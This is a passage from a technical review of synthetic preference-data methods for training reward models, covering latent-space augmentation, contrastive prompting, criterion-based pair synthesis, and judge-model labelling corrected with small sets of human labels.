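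The encoder also uses the labels, since it shares most of its layers between chosen and rejected embeddings but has a separate final layer for each. The same embedding would get a different code depending on its label, so the decoded versions could carry a trace of the label that is unrelated to quality. A head could learn this trace, just as a reward model can learn a paraphraser's style when only the chosen responses are paraphrases. Tao and colleagues found that this arrangement scored far better than sharing every layer or none, so any such trace didn't cancel the benefit.

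### Pairing across prompts

As written, step 6 can pair the chosen response to one prompt with the rejected response to another. No human compared the two, and the assumed winner is often the worse response. Suppose each chosen response is worth 0.5 more than the average for its prompt and each rejected one 0.5 less, while the averages vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. Then 24% of the cross-prompt pairs have the wrong winner, even if every human label was right.

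Sun and colleagues argue for cross-prompt comparisons. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these comparisons make annotators more accurate, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In their setting, however, an annotator judges each cross-prompt pair, whereas LENS assumes the outcome of the comparison.

Another part of their analysis gives a better justification. They train a classifier to recognise chosen and rejected responses one at a time, and show that a low classification error implies a low ranking error. Pairing responses across prompts has much the same effect as training this classifier. Each prompt contributes equally to the winning and losing sides, so the head gains nothing by scoring all responses to one prompt higher than all responses to another. Best-of-N doesn't need those differences, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.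 Pairs with the wrong winner then act mostly as noise, although noise is a real problem when the original dataset is small.

### What the theorems guarantee

Tao and colleagues' first theorem bounds how much of the margin a synthetic pair can lose. Let r* be the best head that unlimited original data could produce. With probability at least 1 − δ,

r*(ê⁺) − r*(ê⁻) ≥ r*(e⁺) − r*(e⁻) − 2 L_r (L_g t + ε)^α.

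Here ε is the largest reconstruction error, and t limits how far the noise moves a code. L_g limits how much the decoder magnifies that movement, and L_r and α limit how quickly the reward changes between nearby embeddings. For noise with standard deviation s in m dimensions,

t = s · √( m + 2√(m ln(4/δ)) + 2 ln(4/δ) ).

With s = 0.1, m = 16 and δ = 0.05, t is 0.64. The theorem guarantees that a pair keeps its order only when the original margin is larger than the amount subtracted, so the guarantee doesn't extend to ambiguous pairs. It also applies only to synthetic pairs made from the two sides of one original pair, not to pairs that cross prompts.

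To check the loss of margin, Tao and colleagues used a head trained on 100,000 real pairs as a stand-in for r*. The average margin fell from 2.86 to 2.64, and 93.9% of pairs kept their order.

The second theorem concerns the head's error, meaning how much higher its expected loss is than that of r*. With N original pairs, the error is at most C√(D/N), where D combines the length of the embedding with the confidence level. If augmentation makes the dataset k times as large, the limit becomes

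C√(D/(kN)) + ((k − 1)/k) · B · N^(−p).

The first term shrinks as k grows. The second is the bias from imperfect synthetic embeddings, which falls only when the autoencoder is trained on more original data. The theorem states that if N exceeds a minimum size, a large enough k makes the error smaller than without augmentation. As published, it therefore does not cover datasets at or below that minimum. Tao and colleagues estimate the minimum at 66 pairs, using fitted values of C, B and p.

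The proof contains an algebra error that reverses this condition. For very large k only the bias remains, so augmentation lowers the limit if B · N^(−p) < C√(D/N). The fitted p is 0.26, so the bias falls more slowly than the original error as N grows, and the inequality holds only for datasets of fewer than about 66 pairs. At N = 1,000 the limit with augmentation is about 1.9 times the limit without it. Two other problems would remain even if the inequality were corrected, so the case for LENS depends on its experiments. Lowering the limit on the error doesn't prove that the error itself falls, and the first term counts synthetic pairs as if they were independent human judgments.

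### LENS against written responses

Tao and colleagues took 1,000 seed pairs from HH-RLHF or TL;DR and enlarged each set to two, four and eight times its original size. They tested each reward model by using it to select the best of 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then scored the selections with Skywork, a gold reward model. The table gives the average gold scores, and only the differences between them are meaningful.

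| Method | TL;DR: original | 2× | 4× | 8× | HH-RLHF: original | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, full fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.23 | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Text, low-rank adaptation | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| Text, head only | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| Text, self-rewarding | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
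| Text, self-evolved | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| Text, IPO | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Direct noise on embeddings | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Gaussian sampling | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| LENS | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.48 | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |

Without augmentation, the head alone is slightly behind full fine-tuning on HH-RLHF and slightly ahead on TL;DR. This comparison is better evidence for small heads than the accuracies at 8,000 pairs and above.

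LENS has the highest score at every augmentation size. The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table (for example, 2.17 instead of 2.20 for HH-RLHF at 8×), but the differences are too small to change the ranking.

In the first three text methods, the language model wrote new responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. The reward model was trained on the complete dataset of over 100,000 pairs, so these methods indirectly used a hundred times more human labels than LENS, which makes LENS's result more impressive. The next three methods, which use the model's own judgments or probabilities to label new responses, did worse than full fine-tuning at every size.

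Simpler changes to the embeddings failed. Gaussian sampling fits a normal distribution to the embeddings and draws new ones from it, and the score fell further as Tao and colleagues added more of these samples. A thousand examples are too few to estimate how an embedding's 4,096 dimensions vary together, so most of the samples probably resemble no real response. Adding random noise directly to the embeddings has a similar problem, because a random step in 4,096 dimensions is mostly in directions that never vary in real text. The LENS decoder, by contrast, starts from only 16 numbers and can produce only the kinds of variation it has learned.

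With 100 seed pairs, fourfold augmentation on HH-RLHF raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. This is a useful gain, since there is evidence for few methods with so few pairs, but the score is still far below the 1.43 reached with 1,000 real pairs and no augmentation.

No person judged any of these responses, and the gold reward model may rely on the same false cues as the models it scores. Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy on responses selected by each reward model and used GPT-4 as the judge instead of the gold reward model. GPT-4 preferred the LENS version to the text-based one in 61% of comparisons. All of these results come from the team that developed the method.

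### Where the gain comes from

The amount of noise matters a good deal. On HH-RLHF with fourfold augmentation, a noise variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, while 0.001 gave 1.63 and 1.0 gave 1.51. Raising the separation weight b from 0 to 0.1 improved the score, but 0.5 and 1.0 made it worse, probably because the synthetic pairs became too easy to tell apart. The weight a on the KL term worked well between 0.5 and 2, but at 5 the score dropped to 1.23, below the 1.43 without augmentation. Bad settings can remove the whole benefit of augmentation. A developer with 100 labels would struggle to find good ones, because comparing settings reliably requires held-out labels or a trusted gold reward model.

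The score of 1.63 with very little noise is still well above 1.43. Part of the gain may therefore come from compressing the embeddings to 16 numbers, which removes detail that the head could overfit, or from the extra cross-prompt pairs. Two simple controls would help separate these explanations: training the head on reconstructed embeddings without added noise, and re-pairing the original embeddings without an autoencoder.

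LENS is much faster than text generation. For eightfold augmentation on one A100 graphics card, LENS made the synthetic data in 0.2 hours instead of 3.6 and completed the whole process in 0.4 hours instead of 5.2. Its autoencoder has 0.5 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the text-generating model, although LENS still needs the large model to compute the original embeddings. Five hours on one card is cheap compared with human labelling, so LENS's speed is a weaker reason to choose it than its scores.

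### Pairs that nobody can read

A synthetic embedding corresponds to no known text, so neither a developer nor a rater can read a synthetic pair to check its label. The closest substitute is to look up the real responses with the most similar embeddings. This may reveal gross errors, but it won't show whether the preference has flipped in pairs where one response is only slightly preferred.

The pairs also work only with the language model that produced the embeddings, so a developer who changes that model has to start again. DPO can't use them because its loss is calculated from the probability of an actual response. Tao and colleagues name the fixed set of embeddings as the method's main limitation, since the embeddings don't adapt when the model or the data change during training.

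Gao and Yang avoid most of these problems by using embeddings only to choose between written responses. They group human comparisons by the difference between the two responses' embeddings and fit a linear head to each group. A language model then writes several responses to a new prompt. One of the heads scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair, unless their scores are too close. Gao and Yang aim to protect the privacy of the people in the original data, so their experiments don't test how few labels the method needs. But the resulting pairs are ordinary text, which people can check and any preference-based method can use.

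## Writing response pairs whose order is known in advance

In Gao and Yang's method, a language model writes several responses and a scoring head then selects the best, so each new pair is only as reliable as the head. A developer can instead decide first which response should be better and then have a language model write the pair to fit. The instructions determine the label, so nobody has to judge the responses afterwards.

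The label can still be wrong, because the language model may not follow its instructions. Responses written to such instructions may also be unlike anything the policy would write. These methods differ mainly in how they create the gap in quality between the two responses.

### Opposite prompts

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, create the gap through the prompt:

1. Make two copies of a user's prompt. Add a short note to each that describes the coming reply, for example as harmless in one copy and harmful in the other.
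2. Have the same language model answer both copies.
3. Label the reply to the "harmless" copy as chosen and the other as rejected.
4. Train a reward model on these pairs and use it for reinforcement learning.

In one of their training conversations, the user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. When LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, answered the ordinary prompt twice, both replies helped the user, so a judge model had little basis for preferring either. When it answered two opposite prompts instead, one reply warned that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences, while the other encouraged the user to go ahead.

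Yang, Klein and colleagues compared this with having LLaMA label ordinary pairs, and tested the reward models on 2,000 human-labelled pairs for each task. When LLaMA-7B generated the data, the reward model trained on pairs from opposite prompts was 64.4% accurate on helpfulness, against 60.6% for the one trained on LLaMA's own labels. On harmlessness the accuracies were 52.4% and 35.6%, so even the better method was barely above chance. With the larger LLaMA-30B, the difference on helpfulness shrank to half a percentage point.

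Another experiment kept the opposite-prompt pairs but used LLaMA to relabel them. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 86% of comparisons on harmlessness. With the 30B model this fell to 55%, and on story outlines the policy trained on relabelled data won 64% of the time. The advantage of keeping the original labels therefore depends on the relabelling model being a poor judge. Current models judge far better than either LLaMA model, so this reason for using opposite prompts is weaker than it was in 2023.

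*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that opposite prompts do not guarantee that the response intended to be better actually is, and adds a step in which the model scores both responses.

### Making a second response better or worse than the first

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, give the language model something to compare against while it writes:

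1. The model writes a first response.
2. The developer fixes the label by deciding whether the second response should be better or worse.
3. The model receives the prompt, the first response, the label and a list of aspects, such as factual accuracy and completeness. It writes a second response that is better or worse on some of them.
4. Optionally, a judge model compares the two responses, and the developer drops the pair if the judge disagrees with the label.

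Given a summary of a Reddit post, for example, the model might write a second version that omits a main point and gets a fact wrong. Unlike Crome, RMBoost can change several aspects at once and needs no labelled pair to start from.

Shen, Xu and colleagues argue that fixing the label first reduces label noise. They compare how often a labelled pair appears in the synthetic data with how often it would appear if people labelled ordinary responses. The ratio,

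β = P_synthetic(x, y₁, y₂, label) / P_human(x, y₁, y₂, label),

acts as a weight, so training on the synthetic data is like training on human data in which each labelled pair counts β times. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 99% of the time, and a judge model reverses 20% of labels at random. The wrong label then appears with probability 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.206 instead of 0.01, and β is about 21. For a pair on which people split evenly, the same judge gives a β of exactly 1. Random errors do their damage on clear pairs, whereas a real judge errs mostly on close ones, so the example probably exaggerates the harm.

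RMBoost has no judge to make such errors. According to the paper, its β is the probability that the model writes the second response given the first response, the label and the instructions, divided by the probability that it writes the same response given only the prompt. To get this ratio, Shen, Xu and colleagues cancel the probability that people would agree with the label, on the grounds that a developer can swap the two responses and reverse the label. Swapping balances how often the first response wins across the dataset, but it doesn't change which of two particular responses people prefer, so the cancelled term still matters. If the model was supposed to make the second response worse and failed, the wrong label gets the same excessive weight as a judge's mistake.

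Whether RMBoost reduces noise therefore depends on how reliably models carry out the edits. The optional judge rejected about 25% of RMBoost's pairs and under 5% of RLCD's. Some of those rejections must have been the judge's mistakes, and keeping the rejected pairs lowered accuracy by about a point or less.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a reward model built on Gemini-Nano-1, a small Google model. PaLM 2-L generated the synthetic data. QA Feedback is a dataset of questions answered from Wikipedia passages.

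| Training data | QA Feedback | UltraFeedback | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 63.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 |
| Judge-labelled pairs only | 56.3 | 62.9 | 68.8 |
| RLCD pairs only | 60.2 | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| RMBoost pairs only | 61.3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Original + judge-labelled | 61.3 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
| Original + RLCD | 64.1 | 88.7 | 76.6 |
| Original + RMBoost | 68.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 |

Adding judge-labelled pairs to the original data made the reward model worse on all three datasets, while adding RMBoost pairs made it better. RMBoost also beat judge labelling with each of the three other reward models that Shen, Xu and colleagues tried. Its lead over RLCD is less certain. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each was measured on 256 test pairs. If so, RMBoost's three leads over RLCD in the mixed data amount to ten, four and two pairs.

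Much of the gain came from the aspects. When the instructions left them out and asked only for a good or bad response, accuracy on QA Feedback with mixed data fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as without synthetic data. Another variant started from an existing good answer and generated only the worse one. It beat standard RMBoost on two of the three datasets, which is encouraging for developers who have good answers but few comparisons.

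These experiments started from about 15,000 to 93,000 original pairs, and synthetic pairs made up 30–50% of each mixture. Accuracy fell in a pilot with seven synthetic pairs for every original one. A developer with 200 human labels and 10,000 synthetic pairs would have a ratio of 50 to 1, far above the ratios at which RMBoost has worked.

### Two weak responses can improve a stronger model

A gap in quality can also come from using two different models. Shen, Xu and colleagues describe ALMoST, a 2023 method by Kim and colleagues that pairs a response from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and labels the stronger model's response as chosen. The gap could also come from giving one model a careful prompt and another a poor one.

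In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the better response in such a pair doesn't have to be good. They hypothesize that a model can improve by learning from the difference between the two responses, even if it could already write something as good as either.

The first test of this idea used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

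In their main experiment, which tested general ability, Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. For each of 271,000 prompts, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the chosen response and the 1.5B version wrote the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling, raised it to 63.0.

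Qwen 3B averaged 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to train, but it was much better at competition mathematics (63.1 against 31.2). Some of the gain may therefore come simply from training on a better model's responses. A pair of weaker models gives clearer evidence. Qwen 1.5B scored only 45.8, but training the Tülu model to prefer its responses to those of the 0.5B model raised Tülu's score to 59.3.

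Model size was a fairly accurate guide to response quality. Labels based on size matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave almost the same final score, 62.9.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. But the Tülu model got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model. Both responses in those pairs were much better than Tülu's own, and DPO made it less likely to write either.

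#### Why the difference can point the right way

The theoretical argument uses a simpler model, a linear classifier that answers yes (1) or no (0). Two teachers with weights θ_c and θ_r answer each question x, and teacher c is the more accurate. Training makes the student more likely to give c's answer, y_c, and less likely to give r's answer, y_r. Each question changes the student's weights in proportion to

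(y_c − y_r) · x.

When the teachers agree, the change is zero, so the student learns only from their disagreements. If the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the better teacher is right in 61% of disagreements. Averaged over many questions, the student's weights move in the direction

v = θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖.

Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the true weights θ*, so that a higher α means higher accuracy. The part of v that points towards θ* has length α_c − α_r, which is positive even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of v contains the differences between the teachers' errors. A short period of training helps the student, whose own cosine is α₀, if

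(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s,

where s measures how far that remainder of v lines up with the student's existing errors. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen errors hardly line up at all. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers at 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues show that at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training has to stop in time, because the student also picks up the teachers' errors as it moves along v.

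Real language models learn from much the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be random. Two models from one family may also differ in some consistent habit, such as how they open a reply. Any such habit is also part of v, and DPO can amplify it strongly, as the test with bold headings shows.

### CAPS: checking what the difference consists of

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, try to make each pair differ mainly in the intended quality. Their method, CAPS, starts from a written criterion such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter, and several models write 20 responses to each prompt. A judge model then scores every response from 1 to 10 twice, once for how well it meets the criterion and once, without seeing the criterion, for overall quality. CAPS thus reintroduces judging, but to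 check a difference that the developer chose beforehand.

The first test asks whether the criterion matters for the prompt. CAPS separates the responses that meet the criterion from those that don't and compares their overall scores:

d = (average of those that meet it − average of those that don't) / pooled standard deviation.

It keeps the prompt if d is between 0.5 and 2. A lower value means meeting the criterion makes little difference to overall quality, and a higher one usually means the contrast is too obvious for the model to learn much from it.

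The second test concerns the individual pair. If Δ_A is the difference between the two criterion scores and Δ_B the difference between the two overall scores, the attribution ratio is

AR = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B).

CAPS keeps a pair only if both differences are positive and AR is at least 0.6. If the chosen response is 2 points better on the criterion but 5 points better overall, AR is 0.4 and CAPS drops the pair, because something other than the criterion explains most of the overall gap.

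Wang, Lu and colleagues used DPO to train two Qwen3 models on 20,000 CAPS pairs or on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer. IFEval and IFBench measure how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Model and preference data | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 82.3 | 25.7 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 84.5 | 32.3 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
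| Qwen3-8B, CAPS | 86.3 | 35.0 | 68.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, none | 85.4 | 27.7 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 | 85.0 | 34.7 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, CAPS | 87.4 | 38.3 | 72.5 | 79.7 |

CAPS did better on every measure, although each figure comes from a single training run. The criteria came from the same 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, so the result doesn't show that synthetic pairs can replace human labels. A fairer, smaller comparison drew the criteria from only 5,000 human pairs. Training on 3,000 CAPS pairs then gave the same IFBench score as DPO on 5,000 human pairs (30.3). With 6,500 CAPS pairs the score rose to 32.3, and adding more pairs brought no improvement.

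The legal experiment is more relevant to a developer with few labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues used about 2,000 provisions of Chinese law as criteria, with no human preference labels. Training on the resulting 6,000 pairs raised Qwen3-8B's score on a benchmark of legal practice from 41.3 to 47.9. Training on pairs drawn at random from the same pool of responses lowered it to 33.4, so the gain depended on the checks.

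### When the reward model learns to recognise the writer

One of the published CAPS pairs shows how a model can learn the wrong thing from a correctly labeled pair. The user asks for several simple ways to say "thank you for your help". The chosen response offers about ten varied phrases, while the rejected one offers five that are nearly the same. The chosen response is better, and the pair gets the highest possible attribution ratio because the criterion scores are 9 and 5 and the overall scores are 10 and 9.

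But the chosen response also opens with "Sure!" and ends with an assurance that all the phrases are natural and polite. If the model that writes most of the chosen responses tends to open this way, a reward model can identify the chosen response from the opening alone. The attribution ratio would not detect this, because a harmless opening hardly changes either score.

Suppose, for example, that the chosen response always begins with "Sure!" and the rejected one never does. The chosen response is one unit better in 80% of pairs and one unit worse in the other 20%, about the error rate that GPT-4o's labels implied for model size. A reward model whose only input is quality gives it a weight of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the opening is also an input, the model can rank every training pair correctly by favoring "Sure!". The weight on the opening then grows without limit, while the weight on quality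 falls towards 0.69. Once the opening has more weight than quality, a response that begins with "Sure!" scores higher than one that is one unit better but doesn't, and a policy trained on this reward learns to write "Sure!".

More accurate labels don't remove the problem. In *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) built about 10,000 safety pairs by taking harmful text posted online, inferring a prompt that might have produced it, and using a safe reply as the chosen response. When they checked 200 pairs, 99% of the chosen replies were appropriate. But many of GPT-4's replies were the same one-sentence refusal, and a second version of the dataset used that sentence in every pair. A reward model trained on the second version could label every pair correctly by detecting the refusal, and might then prefer it for harmless questions too.

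### Designs that make the giveaway less useful

The simplest precaution is to have one model write both responses from nearly identical prompts. Using one model removes differences between writers, although asking for a harmful reply may still change the reply's length or tone. Yang, Klein and colleagues recommend changing as few words as possible between the two prompts, and found that this often matters more than strengthening the contrast.

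Each writer should also produce both winners and losers. In RMBoost, the developer can ask for a better rewrite in half the pairs and a worse one in the other half, so that signs of rewriting don't predict the label. CAPS pairs responses by criterion score instead of by model, which allows a large model's response to lose, and uses each response in at most two pairs. In the "Sure!" example, suppose mixing the writers leaves the opening on the winning side in only 60% of pairs, and the opening is otherwise unrelated to quality. The opening's weight is then log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the weight on quality returns to 1.39, so the better answer scores higher again.

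Mixing models without such a balance can do harm. Wang, Lu and colleagues cite a study of safety training in which preference data from several models raised the success rate of attacks on the trained model from 12% to 51%.

Neutral pairs like Crome's help as well, because they train the reward model to stop rewarding the opening.

The few human labels available are best used on pairs in which the same model, ideally the policy itself, wrote both responses without special instructions, because features typical of one writer then give little indication of which response people preferred. Some of these pairs should be kept out of training to test the reward model. If it ranks new synthetic pairs almost perfectly but does little better than chance on the human-labelled ones, it has probably learned to recognise the writer.

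## Labels from a judge model, corrected by a few human labels

A judge model can label any pair of responses, including two sampled from the policy, so it doesn't need responses written to instructions, which may look unlike anything the policy would write. Its labels often cost a tenth or a hundredth as much as a person's. But a judge model tends to make the same mistakes across pairs, and a reward model trained on its labels learns them. A few hundred human labels can be used to measure these mistakes and correct for some of them.

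### How a judge labels a pair

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used a typical prompt. It contains the user's request and two responses, lists five criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and detail, and creativity where it applies) and asks for a winner, A or B. The choice of criteria matters because one such as "depth and detail" could easily favor longer answers.

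Labelling with a judge model goes back to work on harmlessness. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had a language model choose between two responses by applying a principle from a written list. People still provided the labels for helpfulness. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Judge models often favour whichever response comes first (or second), so developers commonly ask for each verdict twice, with the order swapped. Suppose the judge's log-odds in favour of A should be 0.4, but it adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. It then gives A a probability of 80% when A comes first and 35% when A comes second, so the two verdicts contradict each other. Averaging the two log-odds for A, 1.4 and −0.6, recovers 0.4, or a probability of 60%. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) randomised the order instead. This needs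 half as many judge calls and stops the errors from all favouring the same side, but it doesn't remove the error from each label.

The 60% can serve as a soft label. For a probability p that A is better, the loss is

loss = −p log σ(margin) − (1 − p) log σ(−margin),

which is lowest when σ(margin) = p. A soft label of 0.6 therefore asks for a margin of 0.4, whereas a hard label for A rewards an ever larger margin. If a judge doesn't report probabilities, a developer can sample several verdicts and use the share that favours A. That share measures the judge's consistency, which is not the same as its accuracy.

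Many developers also discard pairs for which p is close to 0.5 or the judge's preference changes with the order of the answers. This removes toss-ups, along with some close pairs from which the reward model could have learned the most. It does not remove confident mistakes, because a judge that reliably prefers long answers will do so in both orders.

### How often judges agree with people

Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 human comparisons, excluding ties, from Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. The model matched 68.1% of the human verdicts. On a smaller test set that Liu and colleagues labelled internally, the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 74.3% and 72.1% of the labels.

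These figures are close to the rates at which people agree with one another, which ranged from 63% to 77% on HH-RLHF and TL;DR. A judge that matches 68% of human verdicts may be wrong less than 32% of the time, because some of those verdicts are themselves wrong. If Arena's visitors pick the better response with probability 0.75, the estimate for HH-RLHF, a perfect judge would match only 75% of their verdicts. If the judge's errors are also independent of the visitors' errors, a judge that matches 68% would be right about 86% of the time.

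Agreement also depends on the type of question. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the verified ones:

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Judge models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |
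| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |

The table probably makes the judges look better than they are. The people who made the verified labels consulted language models and followed guidelines that language models wrote, so some of the agreement may come from shared sources. The table still suggests that a judge benefits a good deal from seeing how people decided similar cases.

### Random errors and shared errors

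The value of a judge's labels depends on whether its errors are random. Suppose, for the sake of calculation, that every human label is correct and that the judge flips each one with the same probability ε. The chance that it favours y⁺ is then

ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(Δ),

where Δ is the true margin. Near a margin of zero, a flipped label carries (1 − 2ε)² times the Fisher information of a clean one. The judge used by Driss and colleagues has ε = 0.319, which makes that factor 0.131, so 110,000 of its labels would carry about as much information as 14,000 clean ones. For clear pairs the loss is greater, and at a margin of 3 the equivalent number is only about 2,900.

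A bias shared by all the labels does not average out. In the earlier toy case, people care only about quality, with a weight of 1. Suppose the judge also gives length a weight of 0.5. If quality and length vary independently, a reward model fitted to 110,000 of the judge's labels will estimate the length weight at 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.007. More labels make the estimate more precise, but it stays 0.5 above the true weight of 0. Combining several judges helps only if their biases differ.

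Driss and colleagues trained a small reward model on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 judge labels for other pairs, and on both sets together. They measured the loss on 547 held-out human comparisons on specialised prompts. The loss was lowest with human labels alone, higher with the mixture, and highest with judge labels alone. If the judge's errors had been only random, its labels should have added as much information as 14,000 clean labels and lowered the mixture's loss below that of human labels alone.

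Shared bias is a likely explanation, but random flips also shrink the margins. In the toy case with one feature, pooling 45,000 clean labels with 110,000 randomly flipped ones gives an estimated weight of 0.52 instead of 1. The reward model would still rank responses correctly, but its test loss would rise.

The labels and the test can also share errors. Li and colleagues found in *Preference Leakage* (2025) that judges tend to favour models trained on data from a related model. The judge and the model that generated the data may be the same, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. A developer who uses one judge both to label the training pairs and to test the resulting policy is therefore partly measuring how well the policy has learned that judge's preferences. Using a judge from another company for the test reduces the risk, although models from different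 companies can still share preferences. Comparing the policy's answers with human judgments is safer.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: people first, then judges at scale

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI combined human and judge labels. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained model-written text, and label quality varied widely.

The first stage involved people and ran for eight rounds:

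1. Language models described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want, and how to decide between the responses. Annotators then verified a selection of the labels. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on judge-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones.
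3. They looked for new pairs similar to those on which the reward model had done badly. If it gave the human-preferred response a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.
4. Several judge models labelled the retrieved pairs. For each pair, the prompt included up to eight similar pairs with their human labels. Liu and colleagues combined repeated verdicts from each judge, and then combined the results across judges.

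The first stage produced roughly a million pairs. The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions without any new human labels. If a pair's existing label matched the preference predicted by the best reward model from the first stage, the pair kept that label. Otherwise, the judge models labelled it, again with human-labelled examples in their prompts.

Liu and colleagues also checked pairs with a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. To pass, a pair's original label had to agree with the second reward model and with either the judges or the first reward model. In total, 26 million pairs passed the curation. Adding the rejected pairs to the training data with their labels reversed improved the results further.

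When people checked samples from this process, they agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. When one of Skywork's older reward models did the filtering, they agreed with 69% and 57%.

#### What the human labels contributed

In the ablations, the judges achieved little on their own. In the first round, filtering extra pairs with judge models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting reward model. Adding similar human-labelled pairs to the judges' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with unaided judging.

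Much of the advantage of human labels over the judge's came from how the annotators worked. In a separate experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Guidelines and background information raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search engines and language models raised it to 74.2. In this experiment, human labels were therefore much more useful than the judge's only when annotators checked the responses carefully.

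Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model either, but adding curated pairs kept raising the score. In an early version of the data, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

Most of the benchmarks in these comparisons were labelled automatically, so preference leakage could have inflated the scores. But the final 8-billion-parameter model also did well on the internal human-labelled test set, where it matched 81.2% of the verdicts, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

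The project used far more human labels than most developers can afford. Liu and colleagues report fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs, but their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months would give roughly 100,000, and the paper does not explain the difference. The ablations cover only the first round. A developer with 400 labels can still copy the cheapest part of the method by putting similar human-labelled pairs in the judge's prompt.

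### Correcting the judge with 400 human labels

Human-labelled pairs can also correct the judge's errors after it has labelled everything. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, each with a response from model A and one from model B, and wants to know how often people would prefer A's. The judge favours A in 70% of the pairs. People check 400 pairs chosen at random. On those 400, the judge favours A 71% of the time and people favour A 62% of the time. The judge therefore overstates A's share by about nine points, and the corrected estimate is

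70% + (62% − 71%) = 61%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the 400 pairs are a random sample. Its precision does depend on the judge. Let d be the share of checked pairs on which the judge and people disagree. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

(d − 0.09²) / 400 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000.

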